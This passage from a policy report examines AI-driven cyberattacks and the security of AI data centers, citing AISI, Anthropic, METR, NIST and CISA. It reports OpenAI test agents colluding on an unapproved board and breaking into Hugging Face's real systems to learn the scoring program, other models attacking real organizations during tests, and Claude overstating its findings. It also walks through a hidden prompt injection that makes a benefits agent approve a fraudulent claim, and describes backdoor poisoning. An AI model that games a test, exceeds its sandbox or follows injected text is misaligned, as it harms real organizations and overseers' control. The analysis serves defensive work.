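AISI also estimates the length of cyber task that each model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The tasks are self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting a weakness. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, the estimated length was 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI had cut the estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026. Over a year, the slower rate would make the tasks about 2.8 times as long and the faster one almost six times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not say whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

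The exact rate is less certain than the direction. AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test can no longer measure the limits of the best models. It also caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, which understates what the models can do. Still, the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. Data on software tasks from METR, a research nonprofit, imply a similar rate of 4.2 months.

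### Less labor and less skill

AI can save an expert labor without making a novice dangerous. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used the company's Claude model to attack about 30 organizations in September 2025 and got into a small number of them. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors it. By Anthropic's own estimate, the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at a handful of decision points. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. The group was well resourced and could already do this kind of work, so the case is little evidence of what a beginner could achieve with AI.

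The evidence on beginners is newer. On November 13, 2026, the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, a free program for testing a network's defenses that criminals and spies have used in attacks. ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets, according to the alert as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. The FBI has seen the intrusions, so its judgment deserves some weight, but the alert doesn't include how many novices succeeded. AISI didn't measure how much the models it tested would help a human attacker.

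ARTEX relies on outside AI models. The FBI most often found cheap Chinese models in the copies that attackers controlled, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, which showed no observable guardrails when a user presented the work as a security test. The most capable American models are harder to misuse. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of prompts designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one prompt in twelve still worked on Astra, but a company that hosts its own model can also monitor accounts and close them.

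When attackers run an open model on their own machines, no company can cut them off by closing an account. In tests AISI ran in 2025, open models trailed the best closed ones on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months. Haigh now puts the gap at 4 to 6 months and expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. AISI has been more cautious, noting earlier this year that past gaps don't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If Haigh is right, attackers will be able to run something like the Zero Energy models without safeguards before most agencies could write, fund and carry out a new security standard.

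### Many intrusions at once

The strongest evidence from real attacks concerns scale. Attacks using ARTEX began by August 2026 and have hit sectors including government, defense, energy, health care and finance. Some took under three hours from choosing a target to gaining privileged access. In South Korea, attackers used ARTEX to steal personal information on about 67,000 people from financial institutions. CrowdStrike, a security company, says one Chinese group used ARTEX agents to breach about 140 targets in 11 days.

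The Vanguard USA reports that a compromise of ConnectWise's cloud backup service gave attackers access to more than 2,250 customers' systems, a widely repeated number. Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) describes the same event as attempted sign-ins to those systems. Until someone publishes how many attempts succeeded, the claim of attempted sign-ins is safer to rely on.

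CISA said in its alert that by November it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such tools at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organizations. According to Greig (2026), *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, a spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies had suffered breaches. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that CISA did not name them. Without a number, nobody outside the government can tell whether the attacks affected a few agencies or most of them.

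Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Britain published this comparison without the underlying counts. Some of the rise may reflect victims who had read that month's warnings and knew what to look for, but that probably doesn't explain all of it. The article also mentions a major AI-driven attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, the country's benefits ministry.

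People have also blamed AI for outages it probably didn't cause. In mid-November, just as the FBI published its alert, days of outages affected Microsoft 365, air traffic, banks and some internal systems at the National Security Agency. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that officials have not linked any of them to ARTEX. Several turned out to have technical causes.

Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce and so concentrated on valuable targets, while everyone else faced only crude automated scans. AI agents make it practical to study an organization's forgotten websites and old interfaces one by one, he says in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). If he is right, an obscure federal office that runs an AI tool on a neglected server can no longer hope that attackers will ignore it.

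Attackers now steal access to AI. Amazon's decoy systems recorded ARTEX agents operating between October 3 and November 5, The Vanguard USA reported. The most prominent campaign stole the digital keys that customers use to reach AI models, then used them to run more agents to steal more keys. An agency with a large AI account is therefore a source of both free computing power and data for attackers.

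### Attacks that nobody ordered

Some intrusions in 2026 involved no hostile person. Between July 11 and 13, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, was not involved.

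METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack's main purpose was to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

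Hugging Face was not the only case. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked "real people and organizations" during AISI's own tests. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after disclosing that its agents had probed US government sites over the summer, though probing a site is well short of breaking into it.

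These incidents are weak evidence about what criminals and spies can do. A developer can run hundreds of its newest agents at once, sometimes without the usual safeguards, and few attackers can match that. But the target of the Hugging Face break-in was a real company, unlike the targets on AISI's ranges. The break-in also shows that an attack can begin on the machines where agents run, with no intruder involved. The main remedy for that kind of attack is better containment at the developer, whereas hostile use calls for better defenses at every possible victim. People defending a network may not be able to tell the two apart during an attack.

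### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders can use the same models, and they have some advantages. They can search their own source code for flaws before an attacker sees the product. They can often obtain the best models legally, while attackers settle for cheaper ones or look for ways around the safeguards. Current attack tools such as ARTEX also give up stealth for speed, and Ireland's cybersecurity agency expects them to run into decoy systems set up to catch them.

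After a flaw is found, someone still has to write the fix, test it and install it on every affected machine, often on a system that people need all day. GitLab cites a forecast of roughly 66,000 newly published flaws in 2026, up from the 59,000 the same forecasters expected in February. If AI helps researchers report more flaws, patching teams will have more to do, and Verizon's figures suggest they were already falling behind.

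By Haigh's estimate, defenders have a lead of four to six months over attackers who use open models. Four months is nearly three times Verizon's median patching time, so in principle defenders could use the best models to find flaws and fix them before similar models reach everyone else. But organizations that don't fully fix most known flaws will waste that lead.

Responding to an attack has a similar bottleneck. Roth observes that an alert can arrive in seconds, while deciding to take a working system offline can still take an hour. A vice president at Elastic, which sells security software, told MeriTalk that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection. He wants AI to handle triage while people keep making the critical decisions. That would help only if an agency has already decided which systems its staff or software may disconnect without asking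 for approval. CISA now urges organizations to name the people who have that authority.

For now, attackers probably gain more from AI than defenders do, at least against organizations that are slow to patch and respond. That could change, since better tools for writing and testing fixes would help defenders where they are weakest. A well-run agency may already gain more from AI than its attackers do.

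The second premise is therefore true, but the evidence for it mainly supports carrying out existing rules faster, and none of it shows a need for new kinds of controls. To defend against AI-driven attacks, CISA advises exposing fewer systems to the internet, patching quickly, using strong logins, limiting permissions and dividing up networks. Haigh admitted that his own list contained nothing new, and said that the necessary tools and standards already exist.

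## Where the infrastructure that hosts AI can be attacked

CISA and Haigh were advising organizations of every kind, but the third premise in the case for new standards concerns only the infrastructure that hosts AI. The premise is that this infrastructure has weaknesses that ordinary security controls miss. A weakness supports the premise only if it is new or much more serious on AI hosts and the usual controls do not address it.

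NIST's draft Special Publication 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson, divides AI data centers into four zones: access, computing, data storage, and management. This layout comes from NIST's earlier work on supercomputers, which AI data centers resemble because both make thousands of processors work as one machine. The draft also uses supercomputers as its point of comparison, so its list of threats includes some that commercial clouds have faced for years, such as one customer's software escaping its isolated environment.

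### Access: the gateway and the prompt

Users, administrators and outside data enter through the access zone, where software checks who they are and what they may use. In an AI data center, this zone also contains the AI gateway, which receives each request for a model, sends it to a suitable server, limits how much each user can request, and filters the model's inputs and outputs.

Gateways for ordinary web services handle requests that have a fixed form. If a caseworker's browser requests claim 4417, software can look up whether that caseworker may see it. A prompt is free text, so if the caseworker types "find similar cases and explain how we decided them", the gateway can't determine from those words which records the model will need. Guo and Tomlinson conclude that the usual permission checks on individual records and functions are often inadequate for AI. They also list login problems,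 poorly tracked interfaces and bad settings as primary vulnerabilities of AI gateways, but these are common problems with known fixes.

Prompt injection has no complete remedy. A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, so an attacker who can add to the material can add instructions. FDD's *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a think tank's comment to NIST, points out that attackers can hide these instructions in a document or an email without access to government systems. Programmers fixed a similar weakness in databases by sending commands and data separately, but language models have no such separation. For that reason, according to FDD, Britain's NCSC concluded that prompt injection may be impossible to eliminate.

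Guo and Tomlinson recommend filters on the model's inputs and outputs, permissions that depend on the context of a request, and a log of every query and response. Some attacks will get past all of these, so an agency also has to limit what a model can do once it has been manipulated. FDD argues that most AI agent failures happen because someone gave the agent authority it should never have had. It recommends starting from the worst outcome the agent could cause and designing the system so that outcome cannot happen, a method that Idaho National Laboratory developed.

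An attacker with a valid account can also copy a model through the gateway. In this attack, called distillation, the attacker sends huge numbers of queries and trains a cheaper model on the answers. A patient user could extract secrets from workload C, the model trained on unpatched federal vulnerabilities, in much the same way. Because the account is valid and each query looks legitimate, a login check won't stop either attack, and the operator has to look for suspicious patterns in the logs.

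### Computing: shared accelerators and fast links

The computing zone holds the accelerators. Operators often share them between customers, either by splitting one chip among several jobs or by giving it to a new customer when a job ends. The accelerators exchange data over links built for speed, often through remote direct memory access, which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving its operating system.

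Security tools usually run in the operating system or inspect network traffic, but traffic between accelerators bypasses the operating system and can be too fast to inspect. SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured* reports on a Lava Labs ranking of ten risks, which found that the links between accelerators are often unencrypted, poorly monitored and highly privileged. An attacker who takes over one machine may therefore reach neighboring machines undetected. To contain a break-in, operators can isolate each customer's part of the network.

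Data left in an accelerator's memory is the simplest of the sharing problems. An operator can fix it by clearing the memory after every job, or avoid it by giving a sensitive workload its own machines. As a customer, the agency normally has no way to check whether the operator does either.

There is less evidence about accelerators than about gateways. Guo and Tomlinson cite a research paper for the Rowhammer attack, but they name no real intrusion that used it or exploited data left in memory. Such an intrusion would be hard to notice, so the lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring.

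Accelerators can also corrupt a model's answers with no attacker involved. Some defective chips pass the factory's tests and later get arithmetic wrong without reporting an error. Google handles this with software checks, hardware screening and redundancy. An agency needs similar checks to keep its models' answers correct and to avoid mistaking a chip defect for an attack.

### Data storage: weights, checkpoints and retrieval databases

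The storage zone contains the training data, the model weights and the documents a model retrieves. Ordinary data centers also store valuable records, but here a few files may contain an entire model.

Large training jobs run for weeks on hardware that fails daily or even hourly, so operators regularly save snapshots, called checkpoints, to resume from. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think tank's study of existing standards, points out that a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. An administrator who stores checkpoints with routine backups may leave the model less protected there than on the machine that runs it. The study recommends treating checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system, with strong controls on access and tampering.

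Agencies that never train a model will more often have a retrieval database. The system converts an agency's documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. When a user asks a question, it finds the closest passages and gives them to the model. If the converted copies don't keep the original access rules, the answer may draw on a file the user isn't allowed to open. An attacker who can add a document to the database can influence every answer that draws on that document, without changing the model.

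Corrupting the training data does more lasting damage. It can plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the model meets a certain trigger. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites a finding by Anthropic researchers that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant one in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number hardly grew with model size, which suggests that a huge training set offers little protection by itself. The result may not hold for the largest models, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Most agencies can't inspect a vendor's training data and depend on the vendor to keep records of where it came from.

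An operator can slow the theft of model weights by limiting how fast data leaves the building. A terabyte takes about 13 minutes to copy over a link running at 10 gigabits per second, and more than nine days at 10 megabits per second. A service that produces only text may be able to operate under such a limit, because its answers to users are small by comparison.

### Management: the controllers beneath the operating system

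The management zone contains the management plane and the security team's monitoring tools. Its most sensitive parts are the baseboard management controllers, which can replace a server's firmware, the low-level software built into the hardware. Malicious code in the firmware that starts a server can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk.

Ordinary servers have these controllers too, but a compromise can spread further in an AI cluster because the same management systems control many tightly linked machines and rely heavily on automation. Renting out whole servers adds another risk, since a customer with full access to a server's hardware could leave malicious code in its firmware that affects the next customer.

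The Foundation for American Innovation recommends placing the management plane in "Tier 0", the class of systems that security teams guard most closely because whoever controls them can control everything else. Operators should isolate its network, harden the routes to the controllers, monitor them where possible and vet firmware suppliers.

A hardware root of trust, a component that nobody can alter after manufacture, adds a check that doesn't depend on the operating system. When a server starts, the component verifies the first piece of software before it runs, and each piece then verifies the next. If someone has changed the startup firmware, the check fails. Passing the check shows only that the software is the approved version, which may itself have a flaw. An intruder using a real administrator's account can also do harm without changing any firmware.

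### Suppliers, power and agents

Attackers can reach any zone through a supplier of hardware, software or models. Few companies make AI chips, so buyers have little leverage over how the chips are built. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, adds that AI data centers depend on some components made in China.

Attackers have already got in through software suppliers. In December 2022 they planted a malicious component in a test version of PyTorch, one of the main programming tools for AI. In 2024 a criminal group called NullBulge poisoned code on Hugging Face and GitHub, where developers share software. Add-ons for agents are a newer route. FDD cites a February 2026 analysis that found 824 malicious add-ons among about 10,700 on the marketplace ClawHub.

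FDD wants agencies to require an AI bill of materials, a list of a system's components and where they came from. When a component is reported to be malicious, an agency can use the list to check within minutes whether its systems include that component, but the list doesn't reveal backdoors that no one has discovered.

An attack on the systems that control power and cooling can shut down everything that depends on them. AI racks are dense and sensitive to heat, so they leave less room for error than ordinary server racks. The likely harm to an agency is an outage, since turning off the cooling doesn't give anyone access to claimants' files. An agency can prepare for an outage with a second site or a way to work by hand.

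AI agents pose a different problem because they already have authorized access. On October 16, 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for organizations that train or test agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. An action that an attacker causes through prompt injection counts as instructed, so it is not a control incident. After an injection, investigators should look for the attacker and the document that carried the injected instructions, whereas after a control incident they should examine the agent and the limits on it.

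Under the practices, operators should give agents as few privileges as possible, allow connections only to approved addresses, and expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations, which few organizations would assume of a human employee. Agents also make logging harder. FDD notes that NIST's control catalog, SP 800-53, relies on tracing each action to a particular actor, which becomes difficult when agents create other agents.

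### Three parties who can't check on one another

The assistant in the benefits office may involve an agency that holds the claimants' files, a vendor that owns the model and a cloud company that runs the machines. Encryption protects the files and the model's weights while they are stored or sent over a network, but the processor needs both in readable form to run the model. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) judges them too immature for AI at this scale. In an ordinary setup, therefore, whoever controls the machine can read the agency's files and the vendor's weights.

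Confidential computing tries to remove that power. The hardware seals off part of the machine's memory so that even the operating system can't read it. The sealed part is a trusted execution environment, or enclave. It works in four steps:

1. The hardware takes a digital fingerprint of the software in the enclave and signs it with a key built into the chip. (This is called attestation.)
2. A separate service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with an approved list.
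3. If they match, the service releases a decryption key that only the enclave can use.
4. The enclave decrypts the weights and the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the answer.

If the system works as intended, the cloud company handles only encrypted data, the agency never gets the weights and the vendor never sees the claimants' data. The accelerator has to be part of the enclave too. Some chips, such as NVIDIA's H100, support this directly. An operator can also attach an accelerator without that support to an enclave on the main processor, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach isn't fully secure.

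They also describe several ways the protection can fail even when the hardware supports it. Attackers may find flaws in the chip or gain physical access to it. If the cloud company stores the decryption keys, an attacker who takes over the right administrator account may be able to change the rules for releasing the keys and obtain them. If one party builds the enclave's software alone, the others can't be sure that it contains no hidden way to send data out. They can solve this by each building the program from the same source code and comparing the results. An old enclave with a known flaw also remains dangerous until someone revokes its access to the keys.

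An agency should ask where its prompts are decrypted. In some designs, the cloud company decrypts them before passing them to the enclave. These designs protect the vendor's weights from the cloud company but leave the claimants' files exposed to it.

Confidential computing also doesn't protect against malicious instructions in a prompt. An enclave will process a document with hidden instructions like any other, and will keep outsiders from observing the processing. The operator can still switch the machine off.

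The phrase "trust dilemma" comes from NVIDIA, which sells chips meant to solve it. Guo and Tomlinson cite the company's *Confidential Computing for AI*, which says the chips' protection lets companies run AI on their most sensitive data. The problem is real, but an agency should rely more on independent tests of the hardware than on NVIDIA's description. The agency will also need to know which security tasks it is responsible for, and the NIST draft is less helpful on that. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, a legal analysis, observes that the draft calls security a shared responsibility but puts more emphasis on what operators must do.

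An agency could reduce its dependence on enclaves by isolating the whole site. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes sites with limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. These limits make such sites unsuitable for most other work, such as running a benefits agent that has to receive documents from the public and send out payments every day.

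### Which assumptions of existing standards fail

The Foundation for American Innovation examined where the assumptions behind widely used standards, including SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 27001, fail in AI data centers. Its main finding is that those standards were not designed for training AI. It studied single-owner, single-tenant sites built to train the most advanced models. Agencies mostly run finished models on shared hosts, which the foundation left for later work. The right-hand column below extends the six gaps it identified to those hosts by inference.

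| Area | Gap at a training site | On a shared host that runs models |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Most traffic flows between machines inside, so inspection at the network's edge misses it | Smaller gap, since every user's request passes through a gateway |
| Management plane | One compromise can spread across the cluster | Same gap, and it may affect several customers |
| Hardware and firmware | Buyers must trust many components from few suppliers | Same gap, with the cloud company between the agency and the suppliers |
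| Model files | Standards don't sufficiently cover the protection of checkpoints | Applies to weights, and to checkpoints if anyone fine-tunes there |
| Detection and response | Monitoring may not keep up, and stopping a job wastes costly computing time | Requests are easier to log, but stopping the service affects the public |
| Physical security | Standards rarely cover signals that leak from equipment, outside classified sites | Matters mainly for workloads that a foreign government would target |

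The clearest example is the failure of inspection at the network's edge. In a traditional network, edge inspection can check most of the traffic that matters because that traffic has to cross the edge. In a training cluster, nearly all the traffic moves between machines inside the network. A shared host that runs models receives more outside traffic, so edge inspection is useful again, but each customer's workload runs next to those of strangers. The foundation's analysis doesn't cover the risk from neighboring workloads, which is the more important problem for most agencies.

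The foundation calls many of the old standards' controls foundational. It recommends starting from NIST's high-impact baseline and adding an overlay that specifies where AI hardware needs something different. It also wants a common vocabulary for AI incidents, with response plans for events such as stolen weights or a poisoned checkpoint. This supports the third premise, but the foundation is arguing for extending the existing rules rather than writing a separate set.

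### Two routes to a false payment

Workload B, the hypothetical agent that approves disability claims and pays them, shows how differently two attacks can reach the same result.

Suppose an intruder steals the password of an administrator at the company that hosts B. The management network is poorly isolated, so the intruder can reach the controllers on B's servers and change their startup firmware. Malicious code now runs beneath the operating system. When the agent approves a genuine claim, the code replaces the claimant's bank account with another. The payment system pays because the instruction is properly formed and comes from a trusted machine. The intruder also controls the server's records, so they show nothing unusual.

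A second login factor could have stopped the intruder at the start, and an isolated management network would have limited the damage. A root of trust could have detected the altered firmware when the server next started. Attestation would then have kept the server from getting the keys it needed to run the agent.

Suppose a fraudster files a claim and attaches a medical report containing text, invisible to a human reader, that instructs the AI agent to treat every requirement as met. The gateway accepts the file because the account is valid and the file contains no malicious software. The agent reads the report along with its own instructions, follows the hidden text, approves the claim and uses its legitimate permission to issue a payment. Secure firmware, a clean supply chain and a working enclave would not prevent this, because the fraudster has not broken into any system.

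A filter that catches the hidden text might miss the next fraudster's wording. A more reliable defense would be to deny the agent that reads documents the power to issue payments. Ordinary software could check each approval against records that the claimant didn't supply, and send mismatches to a human examiner. If that software also compared bank accounts with the agency's own records, and ran on machines with separate administrators, it could stop the first attack too.

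The attack through the management plane is harder to carry out, but it could affect every claim that B handles. The corrupted document yields one false claim at a time, but it costs almost nothing and others can copy it. An infrastructure standard that covered only the hardware and its management would address only the first attack. Guo and Tomlinson avoid this gap by including the gateway and its filters in their draft.

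### Do ordinary failures matter more?

A skeptic could reply that most breaches still come from ordinary failures, so agencies should fix those before they worry about accelerator memory. The most common entry point is now a software flaw, which attackers exploited to begin 31% of breaches, according to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). Stolen credentials accounted for 13%, according to Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026), and lost first place for the first time in the Verizon report's 19 years. Attackers still abused credentials at some point in 39% of breaches, according to *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* from CIS, a nonprofit that publishes security controls.

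These numbers are consistent with the skeptic's case, because an unpatched software flaw is an ordinary failure too. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon's researchers attribute the change more to slow patching than to attackers' use of AI. The attack on B's management plane also began with a stolen password. A second login factor for administrators is a higher spending priority for an agency than confidential computing.

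But the figures don't rule out weaknesses specific to AI hosts. They cover organizations of all kinds, and Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) gives the period as November 2024 to October 2025, before many agencies had given AI agents much work. They describe how attackers got in, which is weak evidence of how far the damage spread. They may also undercount the attacks that are hardest to detect. Firmware tampering can go unnoticed for years, and an agency that pays a false claim after a prompt injection will probably record the payment as fraud.

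The third premise holds in a narrower form. Unpatched management tools, weak logins and untrustworthy suppliers are familiar problems that do more damage on AI hosts, and the remedy is to apply known controls more strictly. But ordinary controls do not cover instructions hidden in content, the memory and links of shared accelerators, or agents that misuse permissions they legitimately hold. Hidden instructions and agents with excessive permissions deserve attention first because they take the least skill to exploit, and because an agency can limit the harm itself by restricting what its agents may do, even on machines it does not own.

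## What binding federal rules already require

The fourth premise in the case for new standards is that current federal rules do not close the security gaps in AI hosts. Few of those rules mention AI, but a rule can cover an AI host without naming it. The premise therefore depends on whom each rule binds, what it requires and by when, and whether it covers AI hosts explicitly, implicitly or not at all.

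### Executive Order 14409

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), assigns tasks to federal officials and none to private companies. It gave officials 30 days, until July 2, to strengthen the defenses of civilian, military and national security systems. The section that sets those tasks is titled "Upgrading American Systems for Advanced AI", but it does not mention data centers or the machines that run models. It covers those machines only because they are among the government systems that officials must defend.

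CISA had to issue binding operational directives to speed up the defense of civilian systems, and it issued one, Directive 26-04, on June 10. The Treasury Department had to form a clearinghouse for government and industry to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and distribute patches. A week after the deadline, the Congressional Research Service still described the clearinghouse as a plan and noted that its funding was unclear because Treasury had not specifically requested any for fiscal 2027.

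The order's main 60-day tasks, due August 1, were the classified tests of AI models and a voluntary framework for developers. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Outsiders can't judge a classified test, and the order doesn't require a public report on any of its tasks. Directive 26-04 is public and detailed enough to try out on an AI host.

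### How Directive 26-04 sets a deadline

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) applies to civilian federal systems. It excludes national security systems and certain systems that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies operate. It covers systems that a company runs for an agency, but the company itself must comply only if its contract requires it, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA releases binding operational directive on prioritizing security updates based on risk*. Agencies must therefore review their contracts.

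The directive replaced two older ones. Under the previous rule for flaws that attackers were already using, agencies usually had 14 days, whatever the system, according to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026). The deadline now depends on four yes-or-no factors:

1. **Exposure:** Can strangers reach the machine over a public network such as the internet?
2. **Exploitation:** Is the flaw in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, its list of flaws that attackers have used?
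3. **Automation:** Can attackers reliably automate every step, from finding a target to exploiting the flaw?
4. **Total control:** Would an attacker gain complete control of the flawed software, or see all the information on the system, rather than only part?

CISA publishes the answers on exploitation, automation and control for every flaw with an official identifier, but each agency has to determine exposure itself.

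The four factors have 16 combinations. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a tool for agencies that are putting the directive into practice, gives the deadline for each one:

| | Partial control, not automatable | Partial control, automatable | Total control, not automatable | Total control, automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited and exposed | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days, with triage | 3 days, with triage |
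| Exploited, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days, with triage |
| Exposed, not exploited | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Neither | Next upgrade | 60 days | Next upgrade | 60 days |

"Triage" means that the agency must also investigate whether an attacker has already broken into the machine. "Next upgrade" means the machine's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, whenever that is.

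Any flaw with three or more "yes" answers must be fixed within three days. CyberScoop gave that deadline for flaws that meet all four criteria, which is true but leaves out those that meet only three. Tenable, which sells tools for finding flaws, wrote that an exploited flaw giving total control is always due in three days, but the table allows 14 if the machine is unexposed and attackers can't automate the attack. Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026) correctly gives the threshold as at least three of the four criteria.

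CISA wanted to let agencies put off most patches so they could install the urgent ones sooner. When it analyzed the flaws at one civilian agency, 1% needed a fix within three days and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade.

### A public AI gateway with an exploited flaw

Suppose the benefits office lets caseworkers reach its AI gateway from home over the internet, and CISA adds a flaw in the gateway's software to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities. Because the gateway is exposed to the internet, the office has at most 14 days to fix the flaw. It has only three days if attackers can automate the attack or gain total control, and if they can gain total control, the office must also carry out a triage. Under the tool's definitions, a flaw that reveals everything stored on the gateway counts as total control, even if the attacker can't change anything.

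CISA's guidance sets deadlines within those three days, according to Inside Privacy. Within two hours of the listing, the office should decide whether the flaw calls for triage. During the first day, it should copy the machine's memory, which is lost when the power goes off, then patch the gateway and start containing any intrusion. By the end of the third day, it should have a report on what happened and what to do next. An AI gateway's memory may contain recent prompts and the keys to the models, so the copy could help show what an intruder could take.

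CISA handled a similar case that fall. Attackers had combined three flaws in Ivanti Connect Secure, an appliance that gives staff remote access to an internal network, according to Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026). CISA added two of the flaws to its catalog on Friday, October 30. Agencies had to fix one by Monday and check for a break-in, and had until November 13 to fix the other. Each flaw gets its own deadline, even when attackers use several together. Separate deadlines can still protect agencies, because fixing one flaw may be enough to stop the combined attack.

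The attack also evaded Ivanti's own tool for detecting tampering, so a clean result from that tool didn't prove a machine was safe. The security company Rapid7 advised customers who suspected a break-in to replace any login credentials that might have leaked. The benefits office would also have to replace the keys to its models, since a stolen key still works after the office patches the gateway.

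Attackers can make many attempts to exploit a flaw before a three-day patching deadline passes. On October 20, 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind up to 70% of websites, warned that a patch for critical flaws was coming. Cloudflare's chief executive said the company, which handles traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws before the public announcement and hundreds of thousands within two hours of it. CISA listed the flaws on October 26 and gave agencies until October 29 to patch them, according to ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*. CISA told organizations that couldn't update immediately to take their PHP systems offline.

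The benefits office could do that with its gateway too, though doing so would cut off caseworkers who work from home. Because the office has that option, the gateway's deadline fits the danger about as well as a patching deadline can.

### A management controller that outsiders can't reach

Now suppose the flaw is in the baseboard management controllers of the servers that run workload B, the hypothetical agent that approves and pays disability claims. The controllers are on an internal network. An attacker who took over one of them could spread to the whole cluster. The flaw gives total control but is not exposed, so the deadline depends on exploitation and automation:

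- If attackers haven't used the flaw and can't automate the attack, the agency can wait for the next upgrade.
- If they could automate it but haven't used it, the agency has 60 days.
- If they have used it but can't automate it, the agency has 14 days.
- If they have used it and can automate it, the agency has three days and must carry out a triage.

None of the four factors measures how far a break-in would spread. "Total control" refers only to the flawed software and the system it is on, so a controller that gives access to a thousand servers gets the same rating as one that gives access to a single server. Total control also doesn't shorten the deadline until someone exploits the flaw, as the identical deadlines for partial and total control in the bottom row of the table show.

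Ranking the controller below the gateway makes sense because an attacker has to get inside the network before reaching it. CISA's directive 23-02 of June 2023 had also told agencies to take management interfaces like the controller's off the internet or put strict access controls in front of them. The two directives that 26-04 replaced covered only exploited flaws and internet-facing systems, so neither set a deadline for an unexploited flaw in an internal controller. If every flaw that could let an attack spread became urgent, staff would have less time for the ones that attackers are using today.

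But the deadline shortens only after CISA learns of an attack. Firmware tampering is so hard to notice that CISA will probably be slowest to catalog the kind of flaw that does the most lasting damage. Attackers do have to get inside first, but a stolen administrator's password may be enough for that. An agency could leave B's controllers unpatched until a rebuild two years away and still comply with the directive.

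An agency may patch sooner, since the deadlines are upper limits, and FISMA requires agency heads to match protection to the potential harm. A careful agency would patch B's controllers among the first, but the directive doesn't require it. The controllers get a deadline that fits the harm a compromise could cause only after someone notices that attackers have used the flaw somewhere.

CISA could fix this by adding a fifth factor for how many other systems the flawed system controls. The change wouldn't have to mention AI, and it would also help protect backup and login servers.

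### Whether agencies will meet the deadlines

Agencies had to revise their patching policies immediately, adapt their processes by early August and start meeting the deadlines in the table by December 7, 2026, so there can be no record of compliance with the whole table before then. CISA was already setting three-day deadlines in October, as the PHP and Ivanti cases show, but the number of agencies that met them is not publicly known.

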